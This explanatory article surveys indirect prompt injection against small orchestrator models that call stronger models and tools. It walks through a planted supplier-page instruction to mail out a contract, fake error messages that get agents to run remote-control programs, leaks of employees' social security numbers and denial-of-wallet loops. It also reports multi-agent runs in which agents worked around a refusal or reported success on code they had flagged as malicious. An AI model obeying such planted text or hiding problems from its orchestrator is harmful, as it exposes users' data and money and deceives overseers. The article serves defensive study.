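# Security of small AI models that direct stronger models and tools

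## How a small model comes to direct stronger ones

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a program that runs code. The model reads a user's request, then calls tools and reads their results until it has an answer or has completed the task. Some agents contain several models. One of them, the *orchestrator*, plans the task, chooses which tools or models to call and combines their results. Because the orchestrator runs at every step, developers who want to save money may pick a small model for the role and let it call a larger, more expensive one for the difficult parts. A *weak orchestrator* is one that is smaller or less capable than some of the models it calls. Its ability to act depends on its *strong tools*, which are larger models and tools with real effects, such as sending mail or running code.

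Much of what an orchestrator reads does not come from its user. Search results, files, e-mails and tool results all enter its context, the text a model works from to produce its next step. Outsiders may have written any of this *retrieved content*. Someone who expects an agent to read a certain page can plant an instruction there, hoping the model will follow it instead of the user. Researchers call this attack *indirect prompt injection*. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attack is possible because language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

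Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI assistant to compare three packaging suppliers on the web and e-mail a summary to a colleague, Maria. A small model runs the assistant and can search the web, open the company's files, call a large model to write the comparison, and send mail. One supplier's page contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the company's current supply contract to an outside address before they finish. The manager never sees the instruction, but the small model reads it along with the prices.

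Every system of this kind needs a *trust boundary*, a point where something stops untrusted input from gaining authority. In the supplier example, the boundary must lie between the page and the mail tool, and the small model is that boundary if the developer has put no other check there.

### Orchestrator-8B

The best-documented weak orchestrator is Orchestrator-8B, which NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong released in November 2025. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) describes its training from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In each turn, the model reasons about the current state of the task, then writes a tool call that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The surrounding program executes the call and adds the result to the context. This repeats until the environment sends a termination signal or the model reaches 50 turns.

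The orchestrator receives every tool in the same format, as a name, a description and a list of typed parameters. The tools used in the evaluation included web search, search over a local index, a code interpreter, and models that write code or solve mathematics problems. They also included four general-purpose models, among them GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-5 is listed in the same format as the other tools, with a description that another model wrote after looking at GPT-5's attempts at ten sample tasks.

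Su and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks. They used the text-only subset of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which consists of PhD-level questions. FRAMES contains questions whose answers draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench consists of customer-service tasks that require tool calls. The costs below are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

| Orchestrator and tools | HLE (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (US cents) |
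|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

These are 2025 results against 2025 models, and the first two rows are more interesting than the two-point lead on HLE. Access to larger models raised Qwen3-8B's score from 4.7% to 30.6% without any new training. Training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds, mainly by teaching the model to call GPT-5 less often, from 6.0 times per task to 1.6. Most of the system's ability therefore comes from the models and tools the small model is allowed to call, and anyone who misleads the small model can use that ability. Attackers have frequent opportunities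 to do this, because 2.5 of the roughly eight calls Orchestrator-8B made per task were searches, which can bring in text written by outsiders.

### What the training rewarded

Su and colleagues trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, a formula scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. For an attempt τ they record how often it called each tool, whether it solved the task, its cost in money and its running time, with cost and time entering as negative numbers. They rescale each of these quantities to lie between 0 and 1 across the batch of attempts, which gives a vector M(τ). A second vector, P, holds the user's preferences, with one weight for each tool and one each for accuracy, cost and speed. The reward is

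R(τ) = M(τ) · P if the attempt solves the task, and 0 if it does not.

Only correct attempts earn a reward. The reward is higher when the attempt costs less, takes less time, or uses tools the user likes, with each factor weighted by how much the user cares about it.

The formula has no term for resisting injected instructions, though it indirectly penalizes some unwanted actions. For the synthetic tasks in the training set, an attempt counts as solved only if the database ends up in the expected state, so an extra booking or payment could turn a success into a failure. But Su and colleagues describe no training task in which a tool result contains a planted instruction, so the model had no occasion to learn to ignore such text. The check is even weaker on question-answering tasks, where GPT-5 acts as judge and compares only the answers. An orchestrator that made a harmful call and then answered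 correctly would be penalized for no more than the price of the call.

The training setup treats confidentiality as a preference. In a sample instruction, an employee explains that the company server holds confidential information and asks the system to avoid outside services where it can. The matching vector gives weight to local search and to two models the company could host itself, and none to web search. This shifts the reward toward local tools but does not forbid outside services, and no code would stop the model from calling one at run time.

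The way Orchestrator-8B's input is labeled also matters for security. Chat models receive input in labeled turns, typically for the system's developer, the user, the model itself and sometimes tools, and they learn in training to give these roles different degrees of authority. Orchestrator-8B receives tool output under the user role, so in the supplier example, the text of the web page would arrive with the same label as the manager's request. The chat templates of some other open models also label tool output this way.

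A separate label for tools would probably help less than one might expect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines how models internally represent who is speaking. When a passage's label conflicted with its style, style dominated, and models represented injected text as user text if it was written to sound like a user. Labeling tool output as user text still removes one cue that could have helped the model recognize a planted line. Su and colleagues did not measure how much that cue helps.

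The paper and its twelve appendices, which cover a pilot study, the benchmarks, tool lists, prices, data generation and the calculation of rewards, contain no adversarial test. In its model card, *Nemotron Orchestrator 8B*, NVIDIA restricts the model to research and development and asks developers to address unforeseen misuse themselves. In its announcement, *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, the company calls systems built from several models "safer" than single large ones, but reports results only for accuracy, cost and speed. The published record therefore leaves open whether Orchestrator-8B is easy to mislead.

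### Small orchestrators in 2026

Several groups have since built on the idea. In *SciOrch*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split scientific questions into parts and send each part to a commercial model chosen from a pool. It averaged 56.66% on 240 questions, 3.74 points above the best single model, Gemini-3-Pro. They rewarded only accuracy, having dropped a penalty for the cost of calls because it produced no worthwhile savings. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports that a trained 9-billion-parameter orchestrator achieves one of the best available trade-offs between cost and performance on GAIA and GAIA2, two benchmarks for general assistants. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists another lightweight orchestrator, ParaManager, which treats agents and tools as one set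 of possible actions.

Companies now sell this arrangement too. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) presents two orchestrators that direct what the company calls "more powerful frontier agent workers", including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The faster one, Fugu, scores the available workers and passes the input to one of them without writing any text, so planted text can influence little in the orchestrator except that choice. Fugu-Ultra has far more freedom because it writes a plan of up to five steps, with a subtask and a worker for each, and specifies which earlier results each worker may see. In training, a plan that the software could not parse earned 0, a well-formed plan with a wrong final answer earned 0.5, and one with a correct answer earned 1. As with Orchestrator-8B, the reward has no term for attacks.

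Anthropic offers a version, described in *The advisor strategy* (2026), in which the larger model only gives advice. A small or mid-sized model, Haiku or Sonnet, runs the whole task, calls the tools and reads the results. When it meets a decision it cannot reasonably make, it consults the larger Opus, which replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. Anthropic contrasts this with the more usual design, in which a large model delegates to small ones. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Haiku scored 41.2% with the advisor and 19.7% alone.

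The advisor cannot call tools, so the cheaper model carries out every action. The cheaper model also determines when to consult the advisor, and it may not do so if it has mistaken a planted instruction for a genuine one. If it does, the larger model could detect the problem, because the advisor receives the full transcript, including tool results, according to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation. The transcript also exposes the larger model to the planted text, and attacks can pass between models this way.

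### The confused deputy

In computer security, this kind of failure is called the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

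Nobody had broken into anything, and the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters": it acted with authority from both its user and its own license, and could not keep the two apart. Adding rules about which files a program could open helped only briefly. New permissions opened security holes and new restrictions broke legitimate programs, and the conditions for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy proposed combining a file's name and the right to use it in a single token, called a capability. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no token for it to give.

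The supplier assistant is a deputy in the same position. The manager has given it access to the company's files and mailbox. The web page has no access to either, but it can supply a file name and an address. If the orchestrator puts them into a tool call, the mail system receives a well-formed request from an account authorized to send mail, and nothing in the request shows that the address came from a web page. A larger model can lack the same information. A request to condense a supply contract for an e-mail would look like an ordinary office task unless the model was also shown the page.

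When nothing else checks the planner's calls, its judgment is the trust boundary. Using a better large model to write the comparison would not change that, and adding a more powerful tool would make mistakes more harmful without making them less likely. Developers can put the boundary elsewhere, for instance through privilege separation, which keeps the part that reads untrusted text from authorizing actions. Otherwise, it matters how often attacks fool a given model. Measuring this requires running attacks and counting how many succeed, because a language model's faults can't be found by working through its rules, as Hardy could do with the compiler.

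### How researchers count

Many studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings, called suites: an office workspace with mail, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a bank; and a travel agency. The suites contain 97 *user tasks*, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and *injection tasks*, which are attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to a stranger. The benchmark pairs each user task with every injection task in its suite and places the attacker's text somewhere the agent is likely to read while doing the user's task. The supplier example would be one such pair. Ordinary code then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whose goal was met, because a language model acting as judge might also be misled by the injection.

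The first version had 629 pairs of user and injection tasks. Current studies use 949, and *SecOPD* (2026) lists 560 for Workspace, 144 for Banking, 140 for Travel and 105 for Slack. All of the added pairs are in Workspace, which still has 40 user tasks but went from 6 injection tasks to 14. At least some of the new injection tasks are data-theft goals from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark whose additions went back into the original. Workspace now supplies 59% of all pairs, so a score pooled over the benchmark mostly reflects how a model behaves with office mail and files.

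Three measures recur:

- *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs or attempts in which the attacker's goal is achieved.
- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- *Utility under attack* is the share that it completes with an attack present.

Denominators can differ between metrics in the same paper. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which uses version 1.2.2, computes benign utility over the 97 user tasks and utility under attack over all 949 pairs, but attack success rate over 929. The attack success rate excludes 20 Travel pairs in which the attacker wants only a sentence in the agent's final answer, because that requires no tool call. Papers also define success under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a user task as completed under attack only if the attack had no side effects. *SecOPD* scores the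 user's task and the attacker's goal separately, so one run can count toward both. Under that scoring, an assistant that sent Maria her summary and sent the contract to a stranger would count as both useful and compromised.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is not capable enough to carry out the attack. To steal the contract, the assistant has to find the right file, attach it and send it to the right address. A model that gets these steps wrong will fail at the attacker's task as well as the manager's. Debenedetti and colleagues give this as a likely reason why more capable models tended to be easier to attack in their 2024 tests. This is a particular problem for small models, whose benign utility is often low, so their attack success rates mean little without their utility figures.

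AgentDojo's standard agent is a single model with mail, calendar, messaging, banking and booking functions, none of which is a stronger language model. The benchmark can therefore test whether the supplier assistant would send the contract away, but not what a misled orchestrator could get a larger model to do.

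## How a misled orchestrator misuses stronger models and tools

In the supplier example, the small model first calls the search tool, which brings the supplier's page and its planted instruction into the model's context. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it adds a step to its plan, with no other visible change. It then carries out that step through its own tool calls. It opens the contract file, has the large model condense the contract for an e-mail, and passes the result and the outside address to the mail tool.

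A misled orchestrator can pass the attacker's request to the large model in its own words, through the same channel as legitimate work. Developers train large models to distrust instructions found in web pages, but that training helps little when the page never reaches the model. Similarly, the mail tool cannot check where the address it receives came from. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this laundering, because the attacker's request comes out looking like the output of a trusted agent.

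### What an attacker gains

The most direct harm a misled orchestrator can do is to act with the user's permissions, for example by sending a file, making a payment or running a program. This requires only a tool that can perform the action, not a large model.

A misled orchestrator can ask a stronger model to do harmful work that the orchestrator might do badly itself. An 8-billion-parameter model might struggle to pick out the commercially sensitive clauses of a long contract, or to write to Maria convincingly in the manager's style, but a frontier model can do both. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an adversary obtained a harmful result by splitting a harmful task among several models that each behaved safely. The adversary in that work chose the models, whereas an attacker who misleads an orchestrator uses models the victim has already assembled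 and paid for. Triedman and colleagues and Naik and colleagues counted executed programs and leaked data, but did not measure how much a stronger model's skill adds to the damage.

An attacker can also waste the victim's money by causing needless, expensive calls. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) terms this a denial-of-wallet attack. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. By changing only text that the agent reads, the server steers it through a long, wordy chain of tool calls and then delivers the correct result, so checking whether the task succeeded would not reveal the attack. A step limit caps the loss, but the limit is often loose. Orchestrator-8B's limit of 50 turns, for example, is roughly six times the number of calls it normally makes.

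Delegation between agents creates a related weakness. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, built web pages that make two agents hand a task back and forth until the software crashes. The attack succeeded in 80% of trials on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and none of the three flagged it unless the developers added security instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 92% of trials. Malla and Siby did not report what the loops cost.

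### Requests from a trusted caller

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. A user asked the system to open a web page, which contained a fake error message. The message was meant to make the system download and run a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. With GPT-4o in every role, the program ran in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator, with 60 attempts for each. When a user asked GPT-4o directly for the same kind of program, it never complied, and it refused explicitly 72% of the time.

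The two requests came from different sources, but the fake error also presented a dangerous action as a routine step toward what the user wanted. Orchestrators depend on error reports to recover from real failures. Older injection templates, which give the model a direct order, succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on the same systems. An orchestrator that resists obvious injections can therefore still follow a false report about the task's progress.

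*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on the same malicious command, delivered in three ways. Seventeen models ran it when it came in the user's prompt, and 15 when it came from a poisoned document. All 18 ran it when another agent passed it on, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, which had refused it when it came from the document.

The test counted a model as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 runs succeeded, so "all 18" does not mean that every attempt worked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust their peers too much. But the receiving agent's only job was to execute what the other agent sent, and the command arrived without the persuasive text that had surrounded it in the document. The models may have complied because the warning signs were gone, not because they trusted a peer. The practical result is the same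 for the supplier assistant, because the orchestrator's restatement also removes the warning signs.

Agents can lose context even when each one acts sensibly on the information it has. In another of Malla and Siby's attacks, a link in an e-mail leads to a fake Amazon login page. The agent that reads the e-mail passes the page to a shopping agent, which requests the user's Amazon login from a third agent. The third agent submits the stored password without having seen the e-mail. Malla and Siby also ran each attack on a single agent with the same model and tools. For each of their three attacks, at least one combination of model and settings was much easier to attack as a group of agents than as a single agent.

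The success rates from 2025 are dated because current models resist crude injections much better. Triedman and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, and the newest model in the comparison by Lupinacci and colleagues is from July 2025. However, the loss of context results from having one model direct others, and it also appears in tests of current models.

### Whether the stronger model refuses

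There is evidence that some strong models notice that something is wrong and refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in the 3,000 runs in which Naik and colleagues used it for every role, and it often identified the planted text as suspicious. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested current commercial coding agents with explicit instructions addressed to automated readers, and the agents resisted them wherever this was tried.

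A refusal by one agent does not necessarily stop the system. In one of the AutoGen runs, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious program itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered that agent to run the code. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, also reports that such attacks can work even when individual agents explicitly recognize the prompt as unsafe. Unless the surrounding software treats a refusal as a reason to stop, the orchestrator may try to work around it.

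A model also needs to see some sign of harm before it can object to a request. A program that hands over control of a computer looks dangerous in any context, but a request to summarize a contract does not. Wang and Mannby measured how much missing context matters in a simulated chain of two models. An attacker misled the first model, which then reported its conclusion to a second model that saw neither the attack nor the original record. The five models tested in the second position, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, gave the wrong answer in 94.7% to 98.0% of cases. When they could see the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases. A model with no evidence except a false report can hardly do better than repeat it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how carefully these models reason. It does show that a strong model at the end of a chain offers little protection if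 it receives only what a misled model passes on.

### When the tool returns the attacker's text

An attack can also reach the orchestrator through a stronger model. Suppose the orchestrator asks a large model with its own web access to research the supplier. The large model reads the attacker's claim that the supplier's bank details have changed and repeats it in a summary. The orchestrator then receives the claim as a result from its most capable tool.

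Naik and colleagues built an attack of this kind against an orchestrator with two agents, one that queries a staff database and one that sends e-mail. The database has a public table and a private one that only privileged users can access. An attacker without access to the private table plants text in the public one and waits for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question. The database agent reads the text, retrieves employees' social security numbers, and returns them with a request to e-mail them to the attacker's address. The orchestrator passes the request to the e-mail agent. The access rules allow the retrieval because the user who asked the question is entitled to the data.

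When one model filled all the roles, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 user queries, depending on the database and on whether the attacker knew its layout. GPT-4.1 leaked them once in every 17 to 56. o4-mini leaked them about once in 500 queries in one of the six settings and never in the others. Even a low rate per query matters when many people in an office use the system every day.

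Wang and Mannby tested the same path in two current products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They placed forged records among genuine files and asked 180 factual questions. An orchestrator either searched the files itself or delegated the search to a cheaper model. They counted a failure when the agent gave the forged answer to a question it had answered correctly without the forgery.

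In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 accepted a set of five forged documents on 1 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, and on 75 when Claude Haiku 4.5 read them. In Codex, a forged expert annotation misled the stronger model on none of the 180 questions when it worked alone, and on 44 when it relied on a cheaper model. These attacks succeeded at most once when the helper was the same model as the orchestrator, so delegation by itself was not the cause.

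Part of the explanation is that Haiku, the cheaper model, often left out a warning. Each forgery contained two clues, an implausible date and a missing reference line. When Opus 5 read the five documents itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs, but Haiku's reports included that warning in only 96. Opus still gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 runs, so the orchestrator also contributed to the errors.

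Codex's stronger model accepted a forged correction notice on 172 of 180 questions even when no weaker model was involved. When Wang and Mannby removed both clues, the agents accepted the forgery nearly every time under either arrangement, so having a stronger model read the text helps only if the text contains something it can notice.

Models also adopted a false report more often when it arrived as a helper's tool result (102 of 120 cases) than when the same text arrived as a message from a peer (18 of 39). In a smaller test, telling the cheaper model to be skeptical of the files reduced failures from 15 of 40 to 1, and telling it to quote the original record reduced them to 3. Wang and Mannby measured wrong answers rather than unauthorized actions, but an orchestrator that pays invoices could do considerable damage with a wrong bank account.

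### Relayed authority

A model can also pass on planted text that has not changed its judgment. Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, studied models that assess NOTAMs, the notices that tell pilots about hazards such as closed runways. Each notice has coded fields and a free-text description, and Brooker planted text only in the description. In the main tests on synthetic notices, two open models presented planted content to the crew as real in 752 of 995 attacked outputs, compared with 2 of 997 outputs without an attack. Of those 752 outputs, 84% presented an invented authority, such as a regulation, an exemption or a directive, and 58% still stated the correct risk level.

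Two professional pilots disagreed about whether this counts as a failure. Of 48 outputs that relayed an invented authority, the pilot who judged what reached the crew marked 98% as compromised, while the pilot who judged whether the safety assessment was right marked 14%. The stricter standard seems better for a chain of models, because the next model may act on an invented permission that didn't affect the first model's verdict. Brooker tested each model alone, however, so the study does not show how often that would happen.

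Current models still do this, but less often. When payloads written in the style of a NOTAM were inserted into real notices, Claude Opus 5.5 relayed planted content in 5 of 80 attacked outputs and GPT-6 Luna in 32 of 80. None of the seven models did so on 60 clean notices. Brooker then added a rule to the system prompt that free text cannot override the coded fields. On 40 attacks written after the rule was final, the five commercial models relayed no planted text, while the two open models each relayed it in 4 cases.

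When an automatic screen for suspicious phrases missed an attack, it sent the model a message reporting no conflict, and six of the seven models then flagged fewer attacks. Qwen3.8-27B flagged 11 of 40, down from 23. The models seem to have treated the message as clearance, much as an orchestrator may treat a confident report from a stronger model.

### Fourteen routes through a six-agent system

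Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared the possible entry points within a single system. Theirs analyzes financial documents with an orchestrator and five specialist agents, for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 attack routes with 50 payloads each and counted an attempt as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. They then tested four defenses, separately and together:

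- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message between agents.
- Sanitization checks each message's structure and length and looks for instructions in it.
- Privilege scoping limits each agent to the tools for its role, through rules outside the model.
- Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in the traffic between agents.

| Where the attack enters | No added defense | Best single defense | All four |
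|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 8.4% (sanitization) | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 9.5% (sanitization) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signing) | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 4.5% (anomaly detection) | 3.4% |

Tool outputs were the most successful entry point, which fits the supplier example. Paul and Nandy report that all four defenses together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, their figures for the four categories average 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes, and the paper does not explain the difference.

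The percentages are hard to apply to current systems. Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which were already old in 2026, and reported the highest success rate among the three for each route. They kept the payloads fixed when they tested the defenses, and they acknowledge that an attack adapted to the defense may do better. They also don't report how many tasks the defended system completes when it isn't under attack, so the defenses' effect on normal use is unknown.

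Two of the defenses would protect the supplier assistant less than the table suggests. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a misled orchestrator would put a valid signature on its own harmful request. Privilege scoping prevents an agent from using tools outside its role. Paul and Nandy report that it stopped every attempt at privilege escalation, but attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time when scoping was the only defense. Sending mail is part of the supplier assistant's role, so a rule that only lists permitted tools would allow the theft.

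### Swapping strong and weak models

A few experiments separately vary the strength of the orchestrator and the strength of the models it calls. Triedman and colleagues did this in CrewAI with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the share of attempts in which the attacker gained remote control of the computer or stole data.

| Orchestrator | Other agents | Control, local file | Theft, local file | Control, web page | Theft, web page |
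|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 68% | 37% | 62% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 65% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 30% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 42% | 43% | 3% |

A weak orchestrator directing stronger agents had the lowest attack success rate in three of the four columns. The stronger orchestrator was easier to exploit in seven of eight comparisons that held the other agents constant. Triedman and colleagues suggest that better orchestrators complete multi-step attacks more reliably. They do not report how well each pairing performs when it is not under attack, so the weak orchestrator may have been less able to carry out the attack.

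Naik and colleagues swapped the roles of their most vulnerable model, GPT-4.1-mini, and their most robust, Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-4.1-mini as orchestrator and Claude in the other roles, the attack never worked in four of six settings and took an average of 84 and 250 queries in the other two. With the roles reversed, it worked about once in every 6 to 16 queries. In those runs, GPT-4.1-mini read the database and paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, and Claude, the orchestrator, did not recognize it. Wang and Mannby also varied the helper model, but only under strong orchestrators. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the forged answer on 4 of 180 questions when its helper was a copy of itself, and on 98 to 148 when the helper was a weaker model.

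In the last two studies, the strength of the model that read the untrusted text mattered most. This suggests that a small orchestrator is safer if it leaves that reading to a stronger model. But Orchestrator-8B and the supplier assistant read search results themselves, and none of these experiments tests a small orchestrator that reads untrusted text itself and can call a stronger general-purpose model. It is still unknown how often the stronger model would refuse a harmful request that the orchestrator had restated, and whether a developer would gain more security from upgrading the orchestrator or the models it calls.

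## Controlled comparisons of small and large models

Several groups have tested whether small models obey planted text more often than large ones by giving different models the same tasks and attacks. Their agents are mostly single models with ordinary tools, so the results concern only how easily an attacker misleads the planner. Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, counted in billions (B).

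Reports from 2023 and 2024, including Debenedetti and colleagues' first AgentDojo tests, often found that larger models were easier to attack with prompt injection. In newer experiments, larger models are easier to attack in some model families and harder in others.

### One attack on fifteen open models

Xu and colleagues made the widest comparison of small models. Before adding any defense, they ran AgentDojo's standard agent on 15 open models, 13 of them between 1.7B and 12B parameters. Each model was tested on the same 929 attacked episodes, with the attacker's goals inserted into a template from the benchmark. Across all models, 2,322 of 13,935 attacks (16.7%) succeeded. The table shows 12 of the models. Its last column divides the attack success rate by utility under attack.

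| Model | Successful attacks (of 929) | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63 | 6.8% | 14.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 115 | 12.4% | 25.6% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 181 | 19.5% | 36.1% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 278 | 29.9% | 50.7% | 0.59 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 6 | 0.6% | 38.5% | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 75 | 8.1% | 41.2% | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 357 | 38.4% | 63.4% | 0.61 |
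| Qwen3.5-4B | 191 | 20.6% | 80.9% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 114 | 12.3% | 84.4% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 3.6% | 17.8% | 0.20 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 131 | 14.1% | 47.1% | 0.30 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 296 | 31.9% | 56.0% | 0.57 |

The number of successful attacks rises with each increase in model size in the Qwen3 family, and rises about sixtyfold from the smallest Gemma-4 model to the largest. But in Qwen3.5, a later generation from Qwen3's developer, it falls from 191 at 4B parameters to 114 at 9B.

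Models of the same size also differ widely. Successful attacks on the four 8B models range from 33 to 296, a ninefold difference, while the Qwen3 models differ about fourfold between 1.7B and 32B. A developer choosing among these models therefore learns more from a model's name than from its size.

Xu and colleagues ran each model once, with any optional reasoning mode switched off. Orchestrator-8B reasons before every call, and these figures don't show whether reasoning first would help a model notice more planted text or lead it to justify obeying that text.

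### Willingness and competence

An attack succeeds only if the model tries to follow the planted instruction and is able to carry it out. Larger models are better at carrying out tasks, so attack success rates could rise with model size even if larger models were no more likely to try to follow instructions planted in a web page.

Dividing the attack success rate by utility under attack gives a rough idea of how much of the attack success rate competence explains. Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of 19.5% (181/929) and completed 36.1% of user tasks under attack, a ratio of 0.54. If a larger model simply finishes more of whatever it starts, both percentages should rise together and the ratio should stay about the same. The ratio is an illustration calculated from the published figures; it is not a standard measure, and Xu and colleagues do not report it.

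In Qwen3, the attack success rate more than quadruples between 1.7B and 32B, but the ratio rises only from 0.48 to 0.59, so most of the increase disappears after adjusting for competence. In Gemma-4, the ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.61, so competence cannot explain the increase. The smallest Gemma-4 model could use the tools, since it completed 38.5% of user tasks under attack, but it carried out only 6 of 929 attacks.

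Utility under attack is an imperfect denominator because a successful attack can lower it. If a model drops the user's task to do the attacker's, the lower utility alone raises the ratio. Dividing by benign utility avoids this problem and produces a similar pattern. The Qwen3 ratios become 0.39, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.45, and the Gemma-4 ratios become 0.02, 0.16 and 0.47.

Neither version of the ratio distinguishes a model that resisted the planted text from one that never read it. Gemma-4-E2B used about 10,200 tokens per episode, roughly half as many as Gemma-4-12B, which suggests that it took fewer steps, so it may have opened fewer of the messages and files that contained attacks. The ratio also isn't adjusted for difficulty, and many of the attacker's tasks are easier than the user's.

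In another test, Xu and colleagues tried a second template on eight of the models, one that also names the tools the attacker wants the model to call. The number of successful attacks rose only slightly, from 1,258 to 1,304 of 7,432. Not knowing which tool to use was therefore not the main reason attacks on these models failed.

Comparing models only by attack success rate could mislead a developer. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest rate of the four 8B models, but it completed fewer than one in five user tasks under attack. Attacks on Qwen3.5-9B succeeded more often, and it completed 84.4% of user tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which tested 13 models on instructions planted in web pages, attributes many low attack success rates to models that failed before producing any usable output.

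### Attempted and completed attacks

A better test would observe willingness directly, by recording when a model tries to follow an injection as well as when it succeeds. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *INFUSE*, which tested 19 models as agents that work in a computer terminal and issue one command per turn. The 40 user tasks included repairing software and deploying a service. The 56 attacks appeared in places such as files, file names and terminal output, and aimed to steal credentials, create administrator accounts or do similar damage.

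Nguyen and colleagues scored each run in two ways. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of the run and marked the run as compromised if the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Ordinary code also checked for signs of the attack, such as a stolen file, a changed credential or a characteristic command. The table compares the open models that differ mainly in size.

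| Model | Compromised, according to the judge | Attack found by code | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 36.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.7% | 11.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9% | 14.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 63.1% |

Each model's percentages are based on 1,622 to 1,977 attacked runs. In the Llama and Gemma pairs, the smaller model was compromised more often, whereas Xu and colleagues found the reverse in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. The gap between the two Llama models shrinks from 7.9 points to 2.3 when code does the counting. The 3B model may have tried to obey planted text more often but also failed more often, which would explain the change. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the larger model was compromised more often. The two models completed almost the same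 share of user tasks, so a general difference in competence probably doesn't explain that gap.

Llama-3.2-3B completed only 13.8% of user tasks, but the judge marked 29.9% of its runs as compromised. An attack may need only one command, while a user's task in this benchmark can take many. A weak orchestrator that can run code may therefore be too unreliable to do its job but still able to cause serious harm.

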